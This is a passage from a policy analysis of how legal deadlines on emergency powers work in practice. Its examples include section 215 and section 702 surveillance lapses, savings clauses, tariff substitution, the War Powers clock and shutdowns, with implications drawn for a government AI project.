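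The evidence that adversaries wait out legislative deadlines is weaker. Emergency sanctions have never depended on a renewal vote in Congress, so their record cannot show how a target would respond to one. The war in Afghanistan shows that a permanent authorization does not guarantee a steady policy. The 2001 authorization had no end date, but the executive branch still created a deadline that the Taliban could wait for. In February 2020 the Trump administration agreed with the Taliban on a date for American withdrawal, which Biden postponed by a few months before withdrawing.

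When emergency powers stay in force, presidents can also more easily use them for new purposes. Canaparo and Larkin point out that Obama used the emergency declared after September 11 to get around spending limits on a naval base in Bahrain. Biden relied on the COVID-19 emergency when he tried to cancel about $400 billion in student debt, which the Supreme Court blocked. Regular renewal votes would have given Congress chances to narrow these powers, though they might not have prevented either use.

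Even an uncontroversial emergency can continue without much scrutiny. According to the Brennan Center, in 2014 Obama terminated the substantive provisions of the 2003 order that declared the Iraq emergency but left the emergency in place. The House declined to end it by 394 to 26 in 2023, and Trump renewed it again in May 2026.

The record therefore best supports default-to-continue for measures that are aimed at foreign targets and have broad support in Congress. It offers much less support when a power mainly affects people at home or is used to pay for something Congress has refused to fund. The border wall and the Canada tariffs are the clearest examples. In each case, both chambers voted to end an emergency the president wanted to keep. Emergency powers over AI would probably resemble these cases more than the sanctions on Libya or Yemen, because a ban on AI training would restrict large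 American companies and a government AI project would need a great deal of public money.

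## Powers that lapse unless renewed: section 215 of the Patriot Act

Unlike a national emergency, section 215 of the Patriot Act needed a vote of Congress to continue. Congress kept renewing it for more than a decade, with one brief gap, before it lapsed in March 2020.

### What section 215 allowed

Section 215 let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears such requests in secret, to order a company or other organization to hand over records. Examples include driver's license, hotel, car-rental and apartment-leasing records, according to the *Joint Statement for the Record* by officials of the Justice Department, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) (Wiegmann, Orlando and Morgan, 2019). Prosecutors in a criminal case can demand similar records with a grand jury subpoena, usually without a judge's approval. The officials wanted a separate power because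 some national security investigations involve no crime and the facts behind a request are often too secret to show a grand jury.

Section 215 also lowered the standard for getting an order. Liu explains that under the earlier law, investigators needed specific facts giving reason to believe that the records concerned a foreign power or its agent. From 2001 they only had to state that they wanted the records for a foreign intelligence, terrorism or espionage investigation, so they could seek records about people they did not suspect of anything. The most extensive example was the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. According to EFF, two federal appeals courts found the program likely to be illegal.

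Two other provisions had the same end date. The roving wiretap provision let investigators follow a target who kept changing phones without getting a new court order each time. The "lone wolf" provision let them monitor a foreigner engaged in terrorism without showing a link to a foreign government or group. Congress added it in 2004 in response to the case of Zacarias Moussaoui, whom the FBI detained in August 2001. Agents suspected that he was planning an attack with an airliner but concluded that they could not tie him to a foreign power, as the law then required for a search of his laptop. As of late 2019, the government had never used the lone wolf provision.

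### What reformers gained at each deadline

Congress first set section 215 to expire at the end of 2005, then moved the date many times.

| Congress acted | New end date | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Winter of 2005–2006** | Early 2006 | Nothing |
| **March 2006** | December 31, 2009 | A relevance standard and a right to challenge orders |
| **December 2009 to February 2011 (three laws)** | May 27, 2011, after the third | Nothing |
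| **May 2011** | June 1, 2015 | Nothing |
| **June 2015** | December 15, 2019 | An end to bulk collection |
| **November 2019** | March 15, 2020 | Nothing |

The Patriot Act originally set end dates for 16 provisions. In March 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent, which moved them from default-to-stop to default-to-continue. It kept end dates for section 215 and roving wiretaps, two of the most controversial, and for the lone wolf provision. Reformers also won some limits on section 215. Investigators had to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records were relevant to an investigation, and recipients of an order could challenge it in court. One of three senior FBI officials had to approve any request for sensitive records, such as those of libraries, bookstores, gun sellers and doctors.

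The next four renewals changed only the date, perhaps because the bulk collection of phone records was still secret.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about the program. Congress missed the next renewal deadline, June 1, 2015, and all three provisions lapsed. One day later it passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which renewed them for more than four years but ended bulk collection. Each request for records now had to name something specific, such as a person, an account or a device, so investigators could no longer ask for everything from a zip code or a phone company.

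The act also banned bulk collection under two permanent powers. One covers devices that record the numbers dialed from a phone. The other is the national security letter, which the FBI can issue without a judge to obtain certain phone, credit and financial records. The surveillance court gained the authority to appoint outside experts to argue for privacy, and the government had to publish more about its surveillance.

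In place of bulk collection, the act created a narrower phone-record program. With a court order, the NSA could obtain the call records of a suspect's phone and of every phone in contact with it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies, reported that 40 orders in 2017 still produced about 534 million records, including duplicates. The NSA then found that phone companies had sent it records it had no right to receive. In 2018 it began deleting everything it had collected under the program since 2015, and in 2019 it suspended the program.

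Wiegmann and colleagues nevertheless asked Congress in November 2019 to make all four powers permanent, including the suspended program. Congress instead extended them for three months. Taylor (2020), in *What Happened to FISA Reform?*, writes that Congress attached the extension to a must-pass bill, with the promise of a debate on reform later.

### How the power lapsed in 2020

By then the renewal had become part of a larger argument over the surveillance law. The Justice Department's inspector general had found numerous errors in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Those applications relied on a different part of the law, but the errors made many Republicans much more suspicious of all of it.

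On March 11, 2020, the House voted 278 to 136 for a bill to renew the three provisions through 2023. The bill would also have ended the phone-record program and stopped the FBI from using section 215 to obtain location data or anything else that normally requires a warrant. Attorney General William Barr supported it. Senators Mike Lee and Rand Paul, both Republicans, considered it too weak and threatened a filibuster, which would have taken up time the Senate needed for pandemic legislation. On March 12, Trump threatened on Twitter to veto the bill. The provisions lapsed on March 15.

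The next day Lee and Paul agreed not to block a 77-day extension, in return for guaranteed later votes on amendments. The Senate passed it by voice vote. The extension would have restored the powers until May 30, retroactive to March 14, but the House was in recess. Savage (2020), in *House Departs Without Vote to Extend Expired F.B.I. Spy Tools*, reported that House members returned on March 27 to vote on pandemic relief and left without taking up the extension.

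In May the Senate voted on the amendments. One would have required the FBI to get a warrant for web-browsing history, and The Intercept (2020) reported that it failed by a single vote. Another, from Lee and the Democratic senator Patrick Leahy, passed 77 to 19 and added legal protections and outside review to the surveillance court's procedures. The Senate then passed the amended bill 80 to 16 (Axios, *House Democrats pull FISA reauthorization bill*, 2020).

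The House now only had to accept the Senate's version, and its leaders planned a vote for May 27. CNN's *Democrats pull bill to reauthorize government surveillance powers* (2020) describes how the plan failed. House leaders had first agreed to a vote on a further amendment to limit the collection of Americans' internet search history. On the evening of May 26, Trump told Republicans to oppose the bill, and the next day he threatened to veto it. The leaders dropped the amendment and returned to the Senate's text, but the Congressional Progressive Caucus, a group of left-wing Democrats, then opposed it.

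On May 28 they withdrew the bill. The House instead voted 284 to 122 to seek a conference, a committee in which the two chambers negotiate a common text. Liu records no further action.

The House majority in March was slightly more than two-thirds of the members voting, and the Senate majority in May was five-sixths. Both were large enough to override a veto, but they had voted for different texts, and supporters lost the House majority after the president opposed the bill. In May, House Republican leaders urged their members to vote against nearly the same bill that 126 of them had supported in March.

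### Why nobody saved it

Several people and groups could have renewed the section 215 power or restored it after it lapsed, but each preferred a lapse to the deal available at the time.

| Who | What would have helped save the power | Why they held back |
|---|---|---|
| **Lee and Paul** | Letting the House bill through in March | They wanted votes on stronger limits first |
| **House leaders** | Passing the 77-day extension in March | They gave no reason, but the House had already passed its own bill |
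| **Trump** | Supporting the March or May bill | He was angry about the Russia investigation and the wiretap of Page |
| **House Republicans** | Voting in May as they had in March | They followed Trump and wanted further changes to the warrant process |
| **Progressive Democrats** | Voting for the May bill | They thought it protected civil liberties too little |
| **Justice Department** | Accepting the May bill | It opposed the Lee–Leahy amendment |

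The Justice Department's choice is the most surprising, because its own investigators used the power. In March it urged the House to pass the extension as soon as possible. By late May it opposed a bill that would have restored all three provisions until December 2023. Its *Statement by Assistant Attorney General Stephen E. Boyd* objected that the Senate's changes would "unacceptably impair our ability to pursue terrorists and spies" and warned that Barr would recommend a veto.

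The Lee–Leahy amendment helps explain this reversal. It would have changed how the surveillance court worked, so it affected more than the three lapsed provisions. The department would have regained some rarely used powers in exchange for new constraints on other surveillance, and it decided the trade was not worth it. This suggests that the department could manage without the powers, at least for a while, although it may also have expected a better offer later.

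Critics of surveillance had even less reason to compromise. Before March 15 they could demand reforms in return for renewal, but after that date the power had already lapsed and would stay lapsed if talks failed. EFF had argued all along that the provisions should expire unless Congress agreed on real reforms.

### What the government lost and kept

For new investigations, the return to the 2001 wording limited the FBI to four kinds of business record and again required agents to have specific facts linking the person concerned to a foreign power. It also removed the safeguards that Congress had added to section 215 since 2001, including the right to challenge an order. The bans on bulk collection under the two permanent powers remained.

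The government kept part of the power after it lapsed. A savings clause, a provision that keeps some uses of a power in force after it ends, made exceptions for investigations already under way and for any offense that had begun or occurred before the deadline. Savage pointed out that the FBI has open-ended investigations of groups such as al-Qaeda and of the spy agencies of Russia and China. If agents discover a new suspect connected with one of them, they can still use the expired power. EFF warned that broad reliance on the exception for investigations would defeat the purpose of the end date.

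In an October 2020 letter to Leahy and Lee, the Justice Department (2020) said the FBI had not used the lapsed provisions in any investigation begun after the deadline. It also said the FBI had not claimed that the president's own constitutional powers allowed the same collection. The FBI had relied on the savings clause in "a limited number of circumstances". The department answered only for the FBI and referred questions about other agencies elsewhere.

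ODNI counts the orders for business records each year, most recently in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026). These figures leave out the separate phone-record program. The last column estimates how many phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers the government obtained.

| Year | Orders | Identifiers obtained |
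|---|---|---|
| **2016** | 84 | 125,354 |
| **2017** | 77 | 87,834 |
| **2018** | 56 | 214,860 |
| **2019** | 61 | 57,382 |
| **2020 (lapse in March)** | 28 | 7,654 |
| **2021** | 11 | 23,157 |
| **2022** | 11 | 55,431 |
| **2023** | 6 | 5,421 |
| **2024** | 8 | 63,260 |
| **2025** | 3 | 268,369 |

Orders averaged about 70 a year before the lapse and about 8 a year from 2021 to 2025. ODNI has not identified any orders under the older, narrower law, so all 39 orders since the start of 2021 appear to rely on the savings clause.

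The number of orders is a poor guide to how much information the government obtained. In 2025, more than five years after the lapse, the government obtained more identifiers from three orders than it did in any other year in the table. The Justice Department (2026) reported that two of that year's three applications did not single out an individual, an account or a personal device.

The lapse was not the only reason for the drop in orders. Wiegmann and colleagues had testified that the number of approved applications had fallen every year since 2012. *New Statistics Confirm the Continuing Decline in the Use of National Surveillance Authorities* (Croner, 2022) shows that the court's orders for wiretaps and physical searches, which the lapse barely affected, also fell, from 907 in 2019 to 430 in 2021. Croner, a former NSA lawyer, finds it plausible that the pandemic and stricter FBI procedures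 after the inspector general's report contributed. But business-records orders fell by more than four-fifths, compared with about half for wiretap and search orders. The larger drop is a rough sign that the lapse had its own effect, and Croner considers the change in the law almost certainly one of the causes.

Investigators also had substitutes. In its 2020 letter, the Justice Department named grand jury subpoenas, national security letters and a type of court order for electronic records. It added that the FBI cannot use criminal tools when no crime is involved and sometimes has too little unclassified information to apply for the court order.

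The published figures cannot be used to measure how often agents switched to these tools. According to ODNI, the FBI issued 9,682 national security letters in 2020, 12,362 in 2021 and 8,865 in 2025. A few dozen requests that would once have gone through section 215 would be too few to notice in totals this large.

### The warnings and the evidence of harm

In *Electronic Surveillance After Section 215 of the USA Patriot Act* (2015), a commentary for the Washington research institute CSIS, Denise Zheng reports that FBI Director James Comey was among those who warned before the first lapse that losing the section would "severely" affect terrorism investigations. Zheng thought the government could most likely get the same information in other ways, though perhaps more slowly. EFF notes that the intelligence agencies reported no disruption after the 2015 lapse, but a one-day lapse is a very weak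 test.

The 2020 lapse is a much better example. On March 16 the Senate majority leader, Mitch McConnell, urged his colleagues to act that week, saying that terrorists and foreign spies "will not wait around" (Congressional Record, *USA FREEDOM Reauthorization Act of 2020*, 2020). Seven months later the Justice Department wrote that the lapse had "created critical gaps in our investigative options". It explained in general terms what agents could no longer do but did not name an investigation that had suffered.

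The lapse may have caused harm without producing a public example, since the details of a failed espionage or terrorism case would probably be secret. Still, officials who wanted the power back had a strong incentive to declassify a good example if they had one. Congress had not restored the power by April 2026, when the Justice Department confirmed that the older law still applied to new investigations. That suggests that few members considered the loss urgent. The lapse probably made some investigations slower or harder, but little in the public record supports the more alarming predictions.

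This outcome depended on the features of section 215, which the government used only a few dozen times a year, could partly replace and could keep using in older investigations. The outcome is weak evidence about heavily used powers such as section 702, a much larger surveillance program that was heading for its own lapse in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). A government AI project that relied on an emergency power for its chips and funding could lose far more at a deadline than the government lost with section 215, particularly if the statute had no savings clause allowing existing work to continue.

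The savings clause may even have made the lapse more likely. Because it let the most important investigations continue, nobody faced an immediate crisis on March 16. Most legislators were willing to renew the power in some form, but each side could hold out for better terms.

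## What carries on after a legal deadline has passed

When a legal power lapses, the activity it authorized may continue. After section 215 lapsed, the FBI could still use it in older investigations. In other cases from 2025 and 2026, the executive branch relied on existing court orders, switched to another statute or argued that the deadline no longer mattered. Many programs also continue past their legal end dates because Congress keeps funding them.

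### How section 702 surveillance outlasted its statute

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets intelligence agencies collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies. The surveillance court approves a certification, a set of general procedures, for up to a year at a time, so the agencies don't need a court order for each target. The government then sends companies directives that require them to help. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

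Section 702 was due to expire on April 20, 2026, and Congress moved the date to June 12 with two short extensions. On June 11 the House rejected another extension by 198 to 218, and the power lapsed the next day. Roll Call reported that 19 Republicans voted against the extension, including some who wanted the FBI to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' messages. All but seven of the Democrats who voted opposed it, largely because President Trump had picked Bill Pulte, a housing official and political ally, as acting director of national intelligence.

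Collection continued because of a savings clause in the *FISA Amendments Act of 2008*. Under the clause, any "order, authorization, or directive" already issued stays in effect until its own expiry date. The court had approved the latest certification on March 17, 2026, so the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) concludes that surveillance can continue until March 17, 2027. The campaign group Demand Progress had made the same point before the April deadline, which it called "real for the statute" but not for the program.

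The clause also preserves the rules that make a directive enforceable. Companies must still comply, and they keep their protection from customer lawsuits. They can challenge a directive in the surveillance court, and the government can ask the same court to enforce it. These rules last until the directive expires or any litigation over it ends, whichever comes later.

Savings clauses differ in what they cover and for how long. The clause for section 215 covers investigations that began before the deadline, however long they last. The clause for section 702 covers the whole program, including surveillance of people with no connection to an earlier investigation, but for no more than a year.

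The executive can influence how much of a certification's year falls after the deadline by timing its renewal request. An order approved on the last day before a lapse would give the program almost an extra year. According to the law firm Wiley's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities*, the government has in the past sought to renew directives ahead of an expiry date for this reason. The court approved the 2026 certification 34 days before the original expiry date.

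The order that keeps the surveillance program going is also secret, so most of the public cannot judge it. Wyden (2026), a Democratic senator from Oregon, wrote to colleagues on June 3 that the court's opinion of March 17 described "serious abuses" affecting Americans. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, one from each party, had asked the administration to publish the opinion by mid-May, but the administration had refused.

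Once the certification expires, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that each application must show probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. It would be impractical for agencies to file hundreds of thousands of these applications, and many current targets would probably not meet the standard. A narrow exception allows surveillance without a court order, mainly of communication lines that only foreign powers use.

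On June 6 the Republican chairs of the Senate Intelligence and Judiciary committees urged the administration to look for other ways to collect the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap. Such an order could not easily replace the power to compel companies, which is the main power section 702 provides.

### The Yahoo precedent

The legal case for continued collection rests partly on a dispute from 2008. The Protect America Act of August 2007, the forerunner of section 702, let the government direct companies to assist with surveillance of people abroad. Yahoo refused, and in November 2007 the government asked the surveillance court to force it to comply. The act expired on February 16, 2008, before the court ruled, but the act also had a savings clause that kept directives in effect "until their expiration".

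Yahoo conceded that the directives it had received were still in effect, but argued that the court's power to enforce them had ended when the act expired. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *In re Directives to Yahoo!, Inc* rejects that argument because the enforcement power was part of the same framework as the directives. The judge saw no reason why Congress would keep the directives in effect but abolish the way to enforce them. Yahoo's reading would also have rewarded defiance, since the court could have enforced a directive against a company that was complying when the act expired, but not against one that had never complied.

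The court ordered Yahoo to comply on April 25, 2008, ten weeks after the lapse, according to the Department of Justice. A higher surveillance court upheld the order in August, though the Congressional Research Service notes that that court did not discuss the effect of the lapse.

The Brennan Center writes that the court resolved the question in this case, but Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said in June 2026 that the theory had "never been tested in court". The precedent is narrower than the Brennan Center suggests. It concerned an earlier statute, and the court did not have to decide whether the directives had outlasted the act, because Yahoo accepted that they had and challenged them on other grounds. But the clause for section 702 is clearer. It expressly preserves the court's jurisdiction, and Yahoo had tried to exploit the lack of such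 wording, so a company that refused to cooperate in 2026 would probably lose.

A company would also have little reason to refuse. Refusal can cost $250,000 a day, and Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told NPR that the court has 30 days to resolve a challenge. The savings clause also preserves companies' protection from lawsuits, which Representative Rick Crawford, the Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee, worried they would lose.

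Five days after the lapse, *World Cup, America 250 face new risk with spy law lapse* (Reilly and Tiron, 2026) reported that Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA lawyer, thought some companies might still delay or insist on a court order. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the same day that telecommunications companies were "so far" still allowing the surveillance.

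Even if Congress writes no savings clause into a temporary law, a general federal statute keeps penalties and liabilities from before the law expired enforceable, unless the temporary law provides otherwise. If a temporary ban on AI training lapsed, the government could still penalize a company that had broken it earlier, but the general statute would not let the government stop new training.

### How the urgency faded

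Before section 702 lapsed, House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that roughly 65 percent of the president's daily security briefing depended on it. A month after the lapse, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that Congress was in no hurry to restore it. The House was waiting for the Senate, and members had turned to a budget bill. The article attributes part of the loss of urgency to continued collection. Representative Derrick Van Orden, a Wisconsin Republican, called the program "sort of dark" but "not really dark".

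Democrats had said in June that they could support renewal once the Senate confirmed a permanent director of national intelligence. The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton to the post on July 28, according to Demand Progress' *Trump Crony Jay Clayton Underscores Need for FISA Reform* (2026), but Congress still did not renew the power. The dispute over warrants remained unresolved, Trump had refused to approve a renewal without an unrelated election bill, and the Senate's Democratic leader had called Clayton's performance at his hearing "abysmal". Although the savings clause did not create these disagreements, it made them easier to leave unsettled because nobody had to explain a sudden loss of intelligence.

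The pressure returned in November, largely because Democrats had won control of both chambers in the midterms and supporters of section 702 wanted to renew it before the new Congress met in January. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Himes supported acting before January because he expected the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". The director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director wrote to Congress, warning that delay would put lives at risk.

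Opponents had reason to wait. EFF and more than 25 other organizations objected on November 12 to adding the renewal to the defense bill without a proper debate. Wyden said in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) that he had never felt so close to real reform. By November 18 negotiators had not settled whether the defense bill would include section 702, and the power was still lapsed in early December.

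The savings clause moved the practical deadline from June 2026 to March 2027, with an election in between. That let reformers hold out for a friendlier Congress, which would have been much harder if collection had stopped on June 12.

### Replacing one tariff power with another

A president who can no longer use one statute can continue a policy under another that serves the same purpose. After the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs in February 2026, Trump imposed a 10% tariff on imports from around the world under section 122 of the Trade Act. The 150 days allowed under that section ran out at 12:01 a.m. on July 24.

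New tariffs took effect as the old ones ended. Wiseman and Anderson (2026), in *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries*, report rates of 10% to 12.5% on 60 trading partners, which supply 99% of American imports. The administration imposed the tariffs under section 301 of the same act, which allows tariffs against countries with "unjustifiable", "unreasonable" or "discriminatory" trade practices. It justified them by saying that these partners had not properly enforced bans on goods made with forced labor. It had proposed the tariffs in June, so they were ready before the deadline.

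The switch took some extra work because section 301 required findings about trading partners' conduct, while section 122 had let the president act quickly and charge one rate for everyone. The findings gave trading partners something to negotiate over. An official said that some countries had tightened their enforcement to qualify for a lower rate. India's rate went from a proposed 12.5% to 10%. The new tariffs also exempted oil, gas, fertilizer and goods that qualify for duty-free treatment under the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada.

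Critics doubted that forced labor was the real reason for the tariffs. Representative Richard Neal, the top Democrat on the House committee that handles trade, called it "too convenient to be taken seriously". Brazil called its 12.5% rate arbitrary and planned a complaint to the World Trade Organization. Human-rights specialists thought the skepticism was reasonable but said the tariffs could still reduce forced labor.

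The deadline did not restore the trade conditions that existed before the tariffs, and it may even have left the tariffs more firmly in place. Section 301 has no 150-day limit, and the tariffs Trump imposed under it on China in his first term survived court challenges. A section 301 measure ends after four years only if no industry that benefits from it asks for it to continue. The administration was also investigating 16 countries for overproduction, which could lead to further tariffs under the same section.

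As with Reagan's export controls, an end date in one statute had little effect because another statute gave the president similar authority. Justice Kavanaugh had anticipated this kind of substitution in his dissent in the tariff case.

The February court ruling had a harsher effect than the July deadline. The government had to refund the tariffs importers had paid under IEEPA, because the law had never authorized them. An expiration normally applies only to the future, so an administration can keep what it collected or built while the power lasted.

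### Declaring the war over: Iran and the 60-day clock

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 applies a default-to-stop rule to combat. A president who sends forces into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours. Sixty days after that report is due, the president must stop using those forces unless Congress has authorized their use or extended the period. The president can take up to 30 more days if the troops need that time to withdraw safely.

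The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on February 28, 2026, and the 60-day limit fell on May 1. That day Trump told Congress that the hostilities had "terminated". On this view, the limit is meant to restrict fighting, so if the fighting is over by the sixtieth day, the president has nothing to stop and Congress has nothing to authorize.

However, the statute refers to "any use" of the forces it covers, which includes more than exchanges of fire. Ships and aircraft that stay in place to threaten a new attack are arguably still in use. The resolution also has no provision for pausing the clock. If a president could stop it with a letter and start a new one with the next strike, a long war could continue as a series of short ones. Trump's argument is therefore reasonable if the fighting has ended for good, but weak if the forces remain ready to resume it.

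Earlier presidents avoided the limit in other ways. Ronald Reagan treated clashes with Iran in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988 as separate incidents. Bill Clinton's administration bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 and later argued that Congress had authorized the campaign by funding it, although under the resolution, spending bills should not be read that way. In 2011 Barack Obama's administration argued that its air campaign in Libya did not amount to "hostilities", partly because American forces faced little danger.

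Courts have been reluctant to rule on whether a deadline has arrived, so the executive it restrains usually decides. In 2000, for example, a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by members of Congress over the bombing of Yugoslavia because they lacked standing, the legal right to sue.

The May letter did not settle the conflict with Iran. In November, a caption in The Intercept cited a Wall Street Journal report that American tanker aircraft had left a base in Britain because of an Iranian threat.

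### Programs that live on appropriations

Congress usually deals with federal programs in two steps. An authorization sets up a program or states how much Congress may spend on it, and an appropriation provides the money. Many authorizations have end dates, but Congress often keeps funding the programs after those dates pass.

In 2024 the Congressional Budget Office linked $516 billion of that year's appropriations to 491 expired authorizations. The largest item was veterans' health care, whose authorization had expired in 1998. House rules let members object to spending without a current authorization, but the House routinely waives those rules.

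An appropriation is itself a law and normally gives an agency enough authority to spend the money, so these figures do not mean that agencies spent half a trillion dollars illegally. In many cases, only a recommended level of spending had expired, and the statute that created the program remained in force.

Continued funding cannot replace every legal power that expires. A hospital can treat patients as long as it has funds, but the FBI's budget did not let agents demand records under section 215 after that provision lapsed. If the authorization for a government AI project expired, it might make little difference as long as Congress kept funding the chips and staff. But if the project relied on an emergency power to take computing capacity from private companies, an appropriation alone would probably not replace that power.

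### What a funding lapse stops

A lapse in the appropriations themselves has much greater effects. Most federal agencies ran out of annual funding at the end of September 2025, and the government shut down for 43 days, from October 1 to November 12. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that agencies would have about 750,000 employees on furlough each day.

The shutdown followed from the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money Congress has not provided or to accept unpaid work, and makes deliberate violations a crime. Before 1980, agencies mostly kept working through funding gaps because they assumed Congress would soon provide the money. That year, Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti concluded that the act required them to stop. Funding gaps then began to halt work because of his interpretation, although Congress had not changed the law.

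The Antideficiency Act makes an exception for emergencies involving "the safety of human life or the protection of property". In 1990 Congress narrowed the exception to exclude routine work whose suspension would not imminently threaten life or property. It still covers a great deal of work. During the 2025 shutdown, air traffic controllers, airport screeners and border agents stayed at work, many of them without pay until the shutdown ended.

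The administration also had other sources of money, which gave officials more freedom to protect favored activities than the term "shutdown" implies. It used research funds to pay the troops in October, and a law from July 2025 had already given immigration enforcement several years of funding.

Even the protected work became harder to sustain. A legal exception required air traffic controllers to keep working without pay, but by early November some airports had too few controllers, and the Federal Aviation Administration ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 of the busiest airports.

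The closest comparison with a government AI project is the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons. On October 20 it sent home about 1,400 employees and kept fewer than 400, mainly to keep the stockpile safe. An AI project that lost its funding could probably also keep guards and security engineers on duty, because theft of a dangerous model could threaten lives. Its managers would find it harder to justify training a new model, but they might have a better case for continuing to run an existing one if hospitals or the military depended on it.

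### Thirty days of control over Washington's police

On August 11, 2025, Trump declared a crime emergency in Washington, D.C., and took control of the city's police. He relied on section 740 of the Home Rule Act, the 1973 law that gave the city an elected government. The section lets a president require the mayor to provide police services for federal purposes, but for no more than 30 days unless Congress extends the period by joint resolution.

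Congress passed no extension, so federal control of the Washington police ended on September 10, as the law required. The mayor, Muriel Bowser, no longer had to make her officers available to the president.

Much of what residents saw on the streets continued because it did not depend on section 740. The president commands the D.C. National Guard under separate authority, and several states had sent their own troops. Federal agents could still enforce federal law. Bowser had also signed an order on September 2 that continued the city's cooperation with federal agencies and set no end date. Guard soldiers were still patrolling the city in late November.

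The 30-day deadline returned command of a local police force to the city, which was the power the statute limited. It did not apply to the wider federal operation. The president could also still declare another emergency, and within a week Trump threatened to do so in a dispute over immigration enforcement.

### What makes a deadline bind

The deadlines that stopped the most had three features:

- **A clear trigger.** Everyone could tell when the D.C. police deadline arrived and when appropriations ran out. The end of "hostilities" is open to argument, and the president gets to argue first.
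- **Third parties who must comply.** The mayor controlled the police once the 30 days were over, and agencies cannot pay their staff and suppliers for long without appropriations. A president can keep forces in place near Iran without the cooperation of anyone outside the executive branch.
- **No substitute.** The tariff deadline was clear and importers could have sued over it, but section 301 was available. The savings clause for section 702 had a similar effect for a limited time.

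An end date does little without the other features. Section 702 had a precise end date and depended on private companies, but the savings clause required those companies to keep complying after it. If Congress hasn't renewed the power by March 17, 2027, the program will face a much firmer deadline, because the companies' duty to comply will end too.

A government AI project that trained models in rented data centers would depend on outside companies. If an emergency power compelled those companies to provide computing capacity, they could refuse once the power lapsed, unless a savings clause kept the orders to them in force. A project that owned its data centers and had several years of funding could ignore the deadline much more easily, and outsiders might not find out for some time that it had continued.

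## How long the clock runs and what a renewal requires

A default-to-stop rule can be a formality or a severe limit on emergency power, depending on how long the executive may act before the first vote, how long each renewal lasts, what majority a renewal needs, and whether the executive may declare the same emergency again after a lapse.

The main American proposal for such a rule is Senator Lee's bill on national emergencies, the ARTICLE ONE Act, which Congress has never enacted. A Senate committee approved an early version 11 to 2 in 2019, and in 2021 the House passed a similar reform as part of a larger bill, according to Protect Democracy's *How the ARTICLE ONE Act fixes a glaring gap in emergency powers* (2023). Another version cleared a House committee in September 2024. Representatives Steve Cohen, a Democrat, and Chip Roy, a Republican, reintroduced the bill on August 20, 2026, according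 to Cohen's office.

The latest bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026). A year earlier, Cohen had introduced a stricter House bill, the *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025* (H.R. 3908). The table compares the two bills with laws in force elsewhere.

| Law or bill | First period | Each renewal | Vote needed to renew | Same emergency again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ARTICLE ONE Act (bill)** | 30 calendar days | Up to a year | Majority of both chambers, then the president | Not in the same presidential term |
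| **H.R. 3908 (bill)** | 20 days on which the chambers meet | Up to a year, five years in all | Majority of both chambers, then the president | Not in the same term, and never after the five-year limit |
| **South Africa, section 37 of the constitution** | 21 days | Up to three months | Majority of all members of the National Assembly, then 60% | No express bar |
| **Canada, Emergencies Act (public order)** | 30 days, if both houses confirm it | Up to 30 days | Majority of both houses | No express bar |
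| **United Kingdom, Civil Contingencies Act** | 7 days after ministers present the rules to Parliament | Up to 30 days for each set of rules | Majority of both houses | Yes, ministers can issue new rules |
| **France, state of emergency law** | 12 days | Whatever period parliament sets | Ordinary law | No express bar |
| **Kentucky, 2021 law** | 30 days for orders that restrict schools, businesses or gatherings | Set by the legislature | Majority of both chambers | Only with the legislature's approval |
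| **Pennsylvania, 2021 constitutional amendment** | 21 days | Set by the legislature | Majority of both chambers | Only with the legislature's approval |

Both American bills exempt most sanctions emergencies by keeping the old rules for a president who relies only on IEEPA. H.R. 3908 extends the exemption to a few related sanctions laws. Cohen complained in his announcement that an emergency from the Carter administration "should not still be in effect". His bill would probably leave that emergency under the old rules, because Carter declared it under IEEPA. A president who used only IEEPA to restrict foreign dealings in AI would not need a vote either.

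### How long the executive acts alone

A short first period limits what the executive can do before the legislature votes, but it also makes legislators vote when they know least and are most frightened. France declared a state of emergency on the night of the Paris attacks of November 13, 2015, which killed 130 people. Within a week, the National Assembly voted 551 to 6 to extend it for three months, and the Senate agreed by 336 to 0. A vote so soon after an attack is a weak check on the executive, which can then cite it as a mandate for months.

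A longer first period gives passions time to cool, but it may also outlast the crisis. Canada's government invoked the Emergencies Act on February 14, 2022, to clear truck drivers and other protesters who were blocking central Ottawa. The House of Commons confirmed the emergency a week later by 185 to 151. The government revoked it on February 23, while the Senate was still debating. Police had already cleared the streets, so the coming Senate vote may have had little to do with the decision. If the act had given the government 30 days before any vote, neither house would have had to take a position.

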